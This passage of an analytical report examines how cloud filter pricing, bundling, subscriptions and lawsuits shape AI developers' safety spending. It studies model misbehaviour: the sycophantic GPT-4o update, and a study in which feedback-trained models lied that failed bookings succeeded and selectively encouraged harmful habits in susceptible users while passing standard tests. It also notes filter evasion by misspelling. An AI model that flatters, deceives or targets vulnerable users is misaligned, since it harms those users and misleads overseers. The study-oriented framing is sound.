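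Filtering used to cost much more. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced cuts that imply earlier prices of $0.75 per 1,000 text units for content filters and $1.00 for denied topics. At those prices, the filters in this example would have cost $5.25 an hour, almost as much as Sonnet. Prices also vary by location. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, on its European site, listed both filters at about €0.26 per 1,000 text units in July 2026.

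### What changes when safety is a product

Revenue from a filter can cover the cost of the engineers who work on it. The example chatbot would bring in about $7,900 a year in filter revenue if it ran day and night. If a team of 50 engineers cost $25 million a year (an invented figure), about 3,200 such chatbots would cover it, not counting computing costs. A manager at AWS can justify that team to a finance department on revenue alone, while an alignment researcher asking for 50 engineers has no sales figure to show.

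AWS regularly updates the models behind its filters, and customers get the new versions automatically. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced a version that handles typing errors better and works in up to 60 languages. People can misspell a forbidden request to get it past a filter. AWS charges the same for the old and new versions, so customers save nothing by keeping the weaker one. They still have extra work, because AWS advises them to keep testing their filters, and an update could start blocking questions that used to get through.

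But the engineers work on the problems that customers pay them to solve. An airline will pay to stop its chatbot from inventing refund rules, insulting travelers or discussing a competitor's flights. Some of these filters also protect travelers, but the airline decides whether they are worth $0.90 an hour.

The customers whose applications most need filters may be the least likely to buy them. A criminal who builds a fake investment adviser on Bedrock would gain nothing from turning them on, and a small company with a tight budget might skip them. Making filters optional leaves the decision to customers who don't bear the harm.

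Separate filters could also reduce the reward for building a safer model. Customers can apply Bedrock Guardrails to models hosted elsewhere, including OpenAI's and Google's, so the airline can change models and keep its filters. If it thinks the filters are good enough, it has less reason to pay more for a developer's safety work. This applies mostly to harmful text, because a filter does little to stop an agent from canceling the wrong booking. The airline would still care how reliable the model is.

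The theory predicted that developers selling through clouds would concentrate on the model and leave more security and compliance work to the platform. This seems partly right, since AWS builds and sells filters that Anthropic would otherwise have to provide. But Anthropic still monitors cloud customers for misuse and vets those who want access to Mythos. The platforms seem to have added a layer of trust and safety work without taking over the work that matters most for catastrophic risk.

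### When AI comes with something else

Google and Microsoft also put AI into products that people buy or use for other reasons, such as office software and search. An employee who uses Microsoft's Copilot assistant in a spreadsheet gets Microsoft's safeguards even if the employer would not have paid for them. But customers' bills don't show how much protection they get, so the company decides how much to provide.

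Both companies publish reports on this work. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), which came out at the start of September, claims that the company invests in responsible AI "with the same seriousness we bring to advancing AI systems". It attaches no dollar figure to that claim. Its most prominent numbers count activity:

- nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI features and products between July 2025 and June 2026
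- more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses" in the same period
- more than 100 operations in 2025 by the team that attacks Microsoft's own AI systems to find weaknesses

The first figure is about ten reviews per working day, which could mean thorough checks by a large staff or quick ones by a small staff. Microsoft also reports that more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite its internal AI rules, but that figure covers only one project, so it is a poor guide to how many people work on safety full time.

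According to the report, employees who build custom AI systems for Microsoft's customers submitted about 30% of the sensitive-use cases, and the company has invested more in those employees. *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks* (Mitchell, 2026) lists practical tools as one of the report's three areas of investment, and Microsoft supplies some of these tools to customers through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. So sales to businesses seem to draw safety staff toward customers' projects, even at a company with plenty of other revenue.

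Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes responsible development as "fully embedded" in the company's product and research work. In 2025, one Google team completed more than 350 exercises in which staff tried to make the company's AI misbehave. The report also covers research on catastrophic risk, including a plan for building very capable AI safely. Its description of monitoring for misuse after launch refers to consumer products. Business customers may therefore do more of this monitoring themselves, though Google could monitor them in other ways.

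Safety staff embedded in product teams can influence a design before it is finished, and a manager can't cut all of them by closing one department. Google could also keep paying them from its advertising revenue through a bad year for AI sales, when a company that sells only AI might have to choose between funding safety researchers and funding its next model.

The same arrangement makes cuts hard to see. Suppose 1,000 engineers at a large company each spend a fifth of their time on safety, equal to 200 full-time staff. If a rushed launch reduces that to a tenth, half of the safety work disappears, but nobody loses a job and no budget line changes. The company could still complete its 350 exercises by making each one shorter.

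Bundling therefore probably protects the work that keeps a large company from embarrassing its main business, such as filtering abusive text out of search results. It does much less to protect research that no product team needs this year, because the managers who decide how embedded staff spend their time usually have a launch date to meet.

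## What do subscriptions and user growth reward in a consumer chatbot?

People who buy their own ChatGPT or Claude subscription deal directly with the developer, not through an employer or cloud platform, and they don't send security questionnaires or negotiate contracts. Subscribers decide each month whether to keep paying, and free users decide whether to come back. PitchBook (2026), an investment-research firm, calls this kind of retention "behavioral rather than contractual".

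### What a flat fee rewards

Under a flat fee, extra use brings in no extra money, but the developer still has a reason to encourage regular use because people who rarely use a service tend to cancel it. If the same share of a group cancels every month, the average member stays for one month divided by that share, so a 10% monthly cancellation rate means an average stay of ten months.

Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each conversation costs the developer 10 cents in computing. The 10-cent figure is invented.

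| Subscriber | Conversations a month | Left after computing costs | Share who cancel each month | Average stay | Total per subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light user | 20 | $18 | 10% | 10 months | $180 |
| Regular user | 100 | $10 | 2% | 50 months | $500 |
| Heavy user | 300 | −$10 | 1% | 100 months | −$1,000 |

The developer does best with the regular user, so it has a reason to help people form a habit but keep their use within what the fee covers. Usage limits cap that use and also encourage upgrades. Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) notes that subscribers who reach their limits can move to a more expensive plan or pay for extra use. On a $100 plan, the heavy user in the example would bring in $70 a month after computing costs. A flat fee therefore gives the developer a reason to discourage extra use only until the subscriber is ready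 to upgrade.

Free users cost money to serve, and the developer earns nothing from them unless they subscribe, see advertisements or bring in other customers. More than a billion people use ChatGPT for free, so OpenAI has a strong interest in whatever makes them return.

### Do subscribers and developers want the same thing?

The case for subscriptions is that the person paying is also the user. A subscriber with a tax question wants a correct answer quickly, and a short conversation uses less of the developer's computing power. A developer that sells advertisements may instead gain from a longer conversation. Bad advice can also drive subscribers away, since someone who loses money on a business idea that the chatbot praised may well cancel.

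The case against subscriptions is that people can only reward what they notice. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit a job may enjoy being told the decision is brave, but may not find out for a year whether it was a good one, and by then may not blame the chatbot if it was a bad one.

Emotional dependence is a harder problem because it gives people a reason to keep subscribing. Suppose the regular users in the example became attached to the chatbot, and only 1% of them cancelled each month. Their average stay would double to 100 months, and the developer would earn $1,000 from each instead of $500, without serving more conversations per month.

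Both cases assume that users' satisfaction guides what the developer does, but they differ on whether the answers that are good for users also satisfy them.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

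OpenAI says it trains the model by scoring its answers to prompts with several "reward signals" and making high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behavior generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the launch tests measured. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' doubts and the users' approval, and it launched the update.

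The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it said the update had combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. Together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so the thumbs-up data is a likely but unproven contributor.

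Neither account suggests that anyone at OpenAI chose flattery to sell subscriptions. But the A/B test measured whether people liked the model and how much they used it, which is roughly what a company would measure to predict renewals, so a team that never discussed revenue could have made the same mistake.

The quick reversal fits the prediction that subscription companies fix problems that a subscriber who is thinking of canceling would notice. The flattery was obvious enough that people complained publicly, and the fix was easy because OpenAI still had the old model. Subtler flattery might have stayed in place for months.

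OpenAI promised several changes to its launch process:

- adding tests for sycophancy
- letting problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- giving more weight to the judgment of people who try the model by hand
- in some cases, letting volunteers try an update before everyone else
- explaining the known limitations of each update

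Most of this is trust and safety work, though adjusting reward signals is also alignment research when it aims to stop a model from putting approval ahead of the user's interests. OpenAI did not say what the changes would cost.

Revenue doesn't explain well which harms OpenAI tested for under its older launch process. For its most advanced models, the company already checked whether a release could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, which few subscribers would pay it to do. It also tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health. But it had no test for flattery, which harms the subscribers themselves. OpenAI was paying researchers to study emotional reliance on chatbots before the scandal, but it made their findings part of the launch process, where they could delay a product, only afterward.

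### Do people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them?

The April update exaggerated a tendency that other models share. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and on descriptions of bad behavior. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. The models also responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

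Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's behavior as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified.

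People who talked to the supportive version rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They rated its answers higher, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The supportive replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain these differences.

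The 13% figure matters most for revenue, but it reflects what people said after one conversation, not whether they renewed a subscription. It also compares a chatbot that always approves with one that always disapproves. Most people would rather return to the first, possibly including those who would like a balanced adviser best. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval.

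Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy and that market forces alone probably won't fix it. The GPT-4o rollback is some evidence against the strongest form of this claim, since OpenAI withdrew a model that its test users liked. But the rollback doesn't show that users got an honest model, because the older November 2024 version of GPT-4o that the researchers tested also sided with people whom the Reddit forum had blamed.

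One way to change the incentive is to measure satisfaction over a longer period, which OpenAI promised to do after the rollback. This would catch bad advice if people see its results within a few months, but it would help less when they don't, such as when someone never learns that a friend was waiting for an apology.

### Training on what people like

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), published five months before the GPT-4o update, tested what happens when developers train models directly on users' ratings. The researchers started with a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other AI models played the users and gave each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations with the retrained model, and repeated the process until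 the ratings stopped rising.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model acted as a travel agent whose booking software had failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users described problems such as drug use to a therapy chatbot, and some rewarded it for encouraging the habit.

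The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognize them from clues in their background, encourage their harmful plans, and give everyone else sensible advice. An ordinary A/B test would have trouble catching this. Among 10,000 users, 9,800 would see no change, while 200 would get harmful advice and rate it highly, so the average rating would go up.

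Williams and colleagues also tried mixing conventional safety examples into the training data, but even when these made up 75% of it, they did little to stop the harmful behavior. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot shifted from outright lies to subtler attempts to steer people away. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no problem, and adding safety examples improved a therapy model's scores even though it was still harmful.

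No real people took part, and the researchers decided how the susceptible users would respond. The experiment therefore shows what training on such feedback does, but not how common the feedback is. A real developer would also combine users' ratings with other signals, as OpenAI does. But the results held for several Google models, the largest about three times the size of the Meta model.

Competition between developers could add to this pressure. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to win over a simulated audience. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose the one they preferred from each pair, and training reinforced the winners. The table shows results for the training method that also taught the models the audience's reasons for its choices. A win rate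 of 50% means the audience chose text from the trained and untrained versions equally often.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Problem | Share of messages before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
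| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The problems usually grew, even though the researchers told the models to stay truthful. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the fifth row. The link between these problems and success is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Qwen misrepresented products more often but gained almost nothing in sales, while Llama attracted more engagement on social media and spread less disinformation.

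Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, which supports part of the method. But reading a single advertisement is very different from talking to a chatbot after using it for a year. The study is best read as a warning about training on an audience's choices, and it doesn't show that competition makes chatbots dishonest.

### Heavy use and loneliness

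One month before the GPT-4o update, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported a trial on how regular chatbot use affects people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or their own choice).

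People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, socialized less with other people, and reported more emotional dependence and compulsive use, even after the researchers controlled for their scores at the start. But the researchers assigned only the format and the topic, and people chose how much to use the chatbot beyond a daily minimum. Heavy use may therefore have made people lonelier, or people whose month was going badly may have turned to ChatGPT more often.

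On average, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) was better designed to test whether chatbots cause such changes, because it assigned some people to the companion chatbot Replika and others to an activity without AI.

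Making a chatbot colder, or steering it away from people's private lives, might not protect users. People who got the expressive voice spent 42% more time with ChatGPT than people who typed, yet at the same amount of use they were less lonely and less dependent. Those advantages faded with heavier use. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones, and heavy users who discussed only impersonal topics became more dependent.

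In the trial, the people most at risk were the heaviest users. In the earlier example, those are the subscribers who lose money for a developer that charges a flat fee. A reminder to take a break could therefore reduce both their dependence and the developer's computing costs. The developer loses this financial incentive if it can sell the same person a $100 plan, or if it earns money from advertisements during each extra conversation.

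### Newer models

These studies can't show whether today's chatbots still flatter people as much. Williams and colleagues and El and Zou used small models, and the MIT trial used GPT-4o. The study by Cheng and colleagues appeared in *Science* in March 2026 but tested older systems. According to its earlier version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the tests took place between March and August 2025, and the newest model was GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 after promising new sycophancy checks, but GPT-5 was only one of the 11 models averaged, so the result is weak evidence of whether those checks worked.

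The 2026 version added an experiment in which Cheng and colleagues showed 801 people the same replies, telling some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Those told it was an AI trusted it less and rated its replies lower, but a flattering reply changed their views of the dispute about as much as it did for the others. A label or disclaimer on a chatbot may therefore do little to protect users from sycophancy.

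People will probably still prefer chatbots that agree with them after any given model is replaced. Even if developers have trained their 2026 models not to cater to this preference, they would have to do the same in every update and accept lower ratings from some users each time.

### Consumers as a route to business sales

Anthropic has a further reason to want consumers, who can lead it to larger customers. The New Republic (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", where a funnel is the path from the many people who try a product to the few who become large customers. For example, someone uses Claude at home and recommends it at work, and the employer eventually buys it for a team or the whole company. Dropbox, Slack and Zoom described their free versions to investors in much the same way.

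Small customers could be worth more to Anthropic than they spend if some of them lead to large ones. Sacra's figures for the year to September 2026 imply that customers that brought in at least $100,000 averaged about $2.2 million each, while the roughly 40 million smaller ones averaged about $230. If one small customer in 10,000 led to a new large customer of average size, that would add about $220 a year to the value of each small one, nearly doubling it. The real rate is unknown, and some of the small customers are already businesses.

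Anthropic is spending more on advertising to attract users. Digiday found that the company's advertising spending rose from $33 million in 2024 to $147 million in 2025, and that its marketing and advertising costs were $273 million higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Claude's audience is still fairly small. eMarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Google's Gemini.

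Selling to businesses could make consumers safer. If a scandal about Claude and a vulnerable user could deter a hospital or a bank from buying, Anthropic has far more to lose than one person's subscription. Consumers also benefit from the reliability work that businesses demand. For example, training a model to point out mistakes in an accountant's spreadsheet may make it more willing to disagree with people in general.

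But business customers test Claude on their own work, such as summarizing notes or writing code, and few of them would check how it answers someone who is lonely. The strategy also gives Anthropic more interest in some consumers than in others. An office worker who can influence a purchase could lead to a large contract, while a retired person or a teenager mostly couldn't. For retired people and teenagers, Anthropic's incentive comes from subscription fees, fear of bad publicity and lawsuits, and whatever its leaders think they owe these users.

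Anthropic told investors that AI's effects on "mental health, cognitive development, and social behavior" are "not yet fully understood". The New Republic argues that the company is recruiting people to help sell a product without knowing how it affects them. The same article credits Anthropic's safeguards, citing a March 2026 test of ten chatbots by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Claude was one of only two that consistently refused to help plan violent attacks, and the only one that tried to talk the would-be attacker out of it. That test concerns harm to other people, though, so a chatbot could pass it and still give a user flattering advice that leads to a divorce.

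A prospectus is also an imperfect guide to a company's motives because it has to reassure investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the commentator thezvi, argues that Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety to sound like a normal company. If so, Anthropic may do more for consumers than its sales strategy would justify. Investors who bought shares because of that strategy could still question the extra spending.

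## Have harms to children and vulnerable users made developers spend more on safety?

Subscribers can't punish a developer for a harm they don't notice, but a bereaved family can sue, a state can demand penalties, and a journalist can report it. The theory predicted that developers paid by consumers would deal with hidden harms mainly after a lawsuit or scandal. OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, a start-up whose users talk to virtual characters, have all faced this kind of pressure since 2024. Comparing the dates of the complaints and the safety measures is a rough test of the prediction.

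### OpenAI and the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, on August 26, in the first suit of its kind against the company (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They argued in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT was a defective product and that OpenAI had failed to warn people about its risks. They also alleged that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement first (Fortune, 2025).

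OpenAI responded the same week with *Helping people when they need it most*, in which it admitted that its safeguards could fail in long conversations and that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. On September 2 it set out a plan for the next 120 days, described in Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). ChatGPT would pass some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI said these models followed its safety rules more consistently. More than 90 physicians in 30 countries would advise on mental health. OpenAI released parental controls later that month and began work on software that estimates a user's age.

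The Raines' lawsuit can't explain all of this work, because some of it had already begun. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5, shortly before the Raines sued, the company said it was developing better tests for mental and emotional distress. The lawsuit better explains the 120-day schedule and the parental controls than it does the research on how the model should answer.

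By December 2026, a California court was handling 33 lawsuits against OpenAI together, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue the company. Eight more states sued on October 14, and Oregon sued on November 17. British Columbia sued in September, after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge in February. Months before the shooting, OpenAI had blocked the teenage shooter's account after the shooter described violent intentions to ChatGPT, but it had not told the police, according to The Insider's *OpenAI запускает отдельную версию ChatGPT для подростков*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report.

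Several of the people in these cases were adults. Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide, was 23. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* reports that Bowen Wan, 31, died after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a plan to stop taking her epilepsy medicine. These are allegations, and medical findings don't establish that ChatGPT caused Wan's death. OpenAI denied responsibility in the Raine case, blaming Adam's "misuse" of the product.

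### How many users are in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025), OpenAI estimated the percentages of users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. The table converts these percentages into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users reported in a January 2026 news story carried by LexisNexis.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
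|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap, since one person can show more than one sign, so adding them up would count some people twice.

OpenAI made these estimates itself and warned that small changes in method could alter them a lot. A detector searching for something rare will flag many people by mistake. Suppose 800,000 of the 800 million users showed signs of suicidal planning. A detector that found 90% of them would correctly flag 720,000 people. If it also wrongly flagged 0.06% of everyone else, or about 480,000 people, the total would be the reported 1.2 million, which is 50% too high. A detector that missed more people could just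 as easily make the estimate too low.

The figures show how many people a bad answer could reach, which is what a safety team most needs to know. Even a perfect count wouldn't show how much distress ChatGPT causes, because any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal for other reasons, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it.

### What the October 2025 update changed

OpenAI updated its default model on October 3, 2025, after consulting more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care practitioners. These clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated the models' responses and advised on the company's approach. OpenAI then measured the results in three ways.

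| Problem | Fall in substandard answers in real use, compared with the August version of GPT-5 | Fall in undesired answers as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Score on automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

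The clinicians' ratings are probably the best evidence because the clinicians came from outside the company, though OpenAI recruited them and some had helped define a good answer. They reviewed more than 1,800 responses and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Their ratings were also the least favorable, with undesired answers falling by only 39%. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would see such failures less often.

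OpenAI did not publish how often its answers to suicidal users fell short in real use before the 65% reduction, so readers can't calculate how many bad answers remain. If 1.2 million of these users each received one answer a week and 10% of answers originally fell short, a 65% reduction would leave 3.5%, or 42,000 bad answers a week. If 1% originally fell short, 4,200 would remain.

In automated tests, the earlier GPT-5 seems to have done best on the risks OpenAI had been testing longest. It scored 77% on the new test for suicide, which OpenAI's standard tests already covered along with self-harm. It scored much lower on psychosis and emotional reliance, which OpenAI added to its standard tests only with this update. The tests may differ in difficulty, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern is similar for sycophancy, which OpenAI didn't test for until users complained.

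The company also kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 13, 2026, more than three months after it reported that clinicians preferred the newer model's answers on all three problems. In the meantime, it sent some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. OpenAI may have kept GPT-4o because some users were attached to it. If so, removing it would have improved safety but hurt the business. Wan was using GPT-4o and died at about the time OpenAI removed it, but her death can't have been the reason because the company had announced the removal two weeks earlier.

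### Character.AI and Meta

Character.AI gave up more than OpenAI did, but took longer to do it. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, became attached to one of its characters and died by suicide. More families then sued. The judge in Garcia's case let most of her claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In the fall of 2025, Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 have back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots.

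Those conversations were the core of the product, so the company probably lost many of its young users. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that Character.AI acknowledged questions about how teenagers should use the technology. The lawsuits probably contributed to the change, but a year is long enough for other causes, such as new laws, to have contributed too. *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that California passed laws on chatbot safety in 2025.

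In January 2026, Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others on undisclosed terms. Google employed both founders by then, but said it had no role in designing Character.AI's models. The families' decision to sue Google as well as Character.AI resembles one of Shavell's remedies for firms that can't pay for the harm they cause, which is to make wealthier partners liable too. The risk of such lawsuits could make large companies more careful about which start-ups they get involved with.

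In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had allowed its chatbots to have romantic and sexual conversations with children, and Senator Josh Hawley then opened an investigation, according to The New Republic. The investigation doesn't show whether Meta hired anyone or retrained a model in response, so the episode is weak evidence about its spending.

Meta's outside investors also have less power to demand changes because Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls 60.4% of the votes with 13.4% of the economic ownership. Investors who worry about lawsuits can sell their shares but can't outvote him.

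### What triggered each measure

A safety measure that follows a lawsuit may have had other causes, so the table separates measures with some direct evidence of a link from those where the dates show only the order of events.

| Pressure | Later measure | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia sues Character.AI, October 2024, followed by other families | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors, fall 2025 | Moderate: the company mentioned public questions about teenagers, but a year had passed |
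| The Raines sue OpenAI, August 2025 | 120-day plan and parental controls, September 2025 | Fairly strong: OpenAI responded within days |
| The Raines sue OpenAI, August 2025 | Model update, October 2025 | Mostly sequence: OpenAI had already begun work on distress |
| Seven more suits over psychological harm, 2025 | Age estimation launched, January 2026 | Mostly sequence: work began before most of these suits |
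| Many suits over GPT-4o, from 2025 | GPT-4o removed, February 2026 | Sequence only |
| Family and state lawsuits, with a share offering planned | ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Moderate: reporters made the connection, not the company |

None of these measures required a verdict. A lawsuit costs a developer money and brings bad publicity from the day a family files it, and the family's lawyers can question staff and demand internal documents. In a March 2026 document for investors, OpenAI listed the lawsuits among the top risks to its business.

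Paying customers are mostly absent from these explanations. Parents mattered much more as plaintiffs than as subscribers, and regulators usually became involved after the families did. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are a partial exception. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reports that they had warned OpenAI before it published its October 2025 figures.

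This broadly fits the prediction. OpenAI had some protections for suicidal users before anyone sued, but it added parental controls and limits on emotional reliance later. Character.AI accepted losing users to address a hidden harm, but it did so after the lawsuits, so its decision doesn't count against the prediction.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. Users aged 13 to 17 enter it automatically if they give their age or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18. The teen version restricts material on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sex, and it must not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or suggest that it has feelings.

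Most of ChatGPT for Teens was not new. *ChatGPT for Teens je chatbot pro nezletilé*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, compared the launch with OpenAI's earlier features. OpenAI had already introduced a homework-tutoring mode in July 2025, parental controls in September 2025 and age estimation in January 2026. The additions included scheduled study hours, a check for students trying to get around their homework, stricter rules on the chatbot pretending to have feelings, and alerts to parents about eating disorders. An announcement can therefore suggest much more new spending than took place.

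Parents can set hours when the chatbot is unavailable and receive alerts in a few high-risk situations, but they can't read the conversations. Lauren Jonas, who leads OpenAI's work on teenagers and families, said some alerts took time because the company had to weigh teenagers' privacy against the seriousness of the harm. A teenager who expects a parent to read everything may stop asking for help. The alerts also work only if a parent links accounts, so they don't help teenagers whose parents don't know about ChatGPT or don't care.

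Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, rated the new version an "unacceptable risk" on October 7. The chatbot offered no hotline, professional or other medical resource in response to 25% of more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, according to Oregon's complaint, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). This doesn't contradict OpenAI's 91% score on its own suicide test, because the two tests used different prompts, model versions and definitions of a good answer. But it suggests that a company's tests of its own product are a poor substitute for outside ones.

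In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, the technology journalist Mike Elgan (2026) argues that the teen version proves OpenAI can turn off harmful features, and that it leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. He is partly right, because a chatbot's pretended affection can harm a lonely 30-year-old as well as a teenager. But the October 2025 update and the break reminders applied to adults too, and some of the teen restrictions would make the product worse for adults with good reasons to discuss violence or sex. Having built the teen version, OpenAI could offer adults the same limits as an option at little extra cost.

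### Adult content and age checks

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to find out which users were children. Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults who verified their age, on the principle of treating "adult users like adults". He planned to launch it in December, but OpenAI postponed it to the first quarter of 2026.

The age-estimation software put likely minors under stricter rules and would also have kept them away from the new adult content. OpenAI had started building it in September 2025, before Altman's announcement, and kept using it after the adult plan stalled. So revenue from adult content was probably not the original reason for the software, though it may have been a reason to launch it quickly.

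Selling explicit content would also have made the software's mistakes more serious. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the software was wrong about 10% of the time in internal tests. If a service had 100 million users, 10 million of them minors, and the software were wrong 10% of the time for both groups, it would treat one million minors as adults and nine million adults as minors. Half of the 18 million accounts in teen mode would then belong to adults. OpenAI could miss fewer minors by making the software more cautious, but that would annoy more adults, some of whom pay.

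Adults whom the software wrongly puts in teen mode can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company. According to SMARTmania, some countries require an identity document instead of the selfie or in addition to it. Users give up some privacy by doing this, and a few may leave rather than comply. OpenAI has not published how often the software mistakes adults for teens or teens for adults, as a child-safety expert complained in Channel 24's *ChatGPT для подростков уже запущен, но у экспертов есть серьезные сомнения*.

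In March 2026 OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely. The company said it wanted to concentrate on higher priorities, including a more capable and personalized ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. The Financial Times, as summarized by The Next Web, gave a longer list of reasons:

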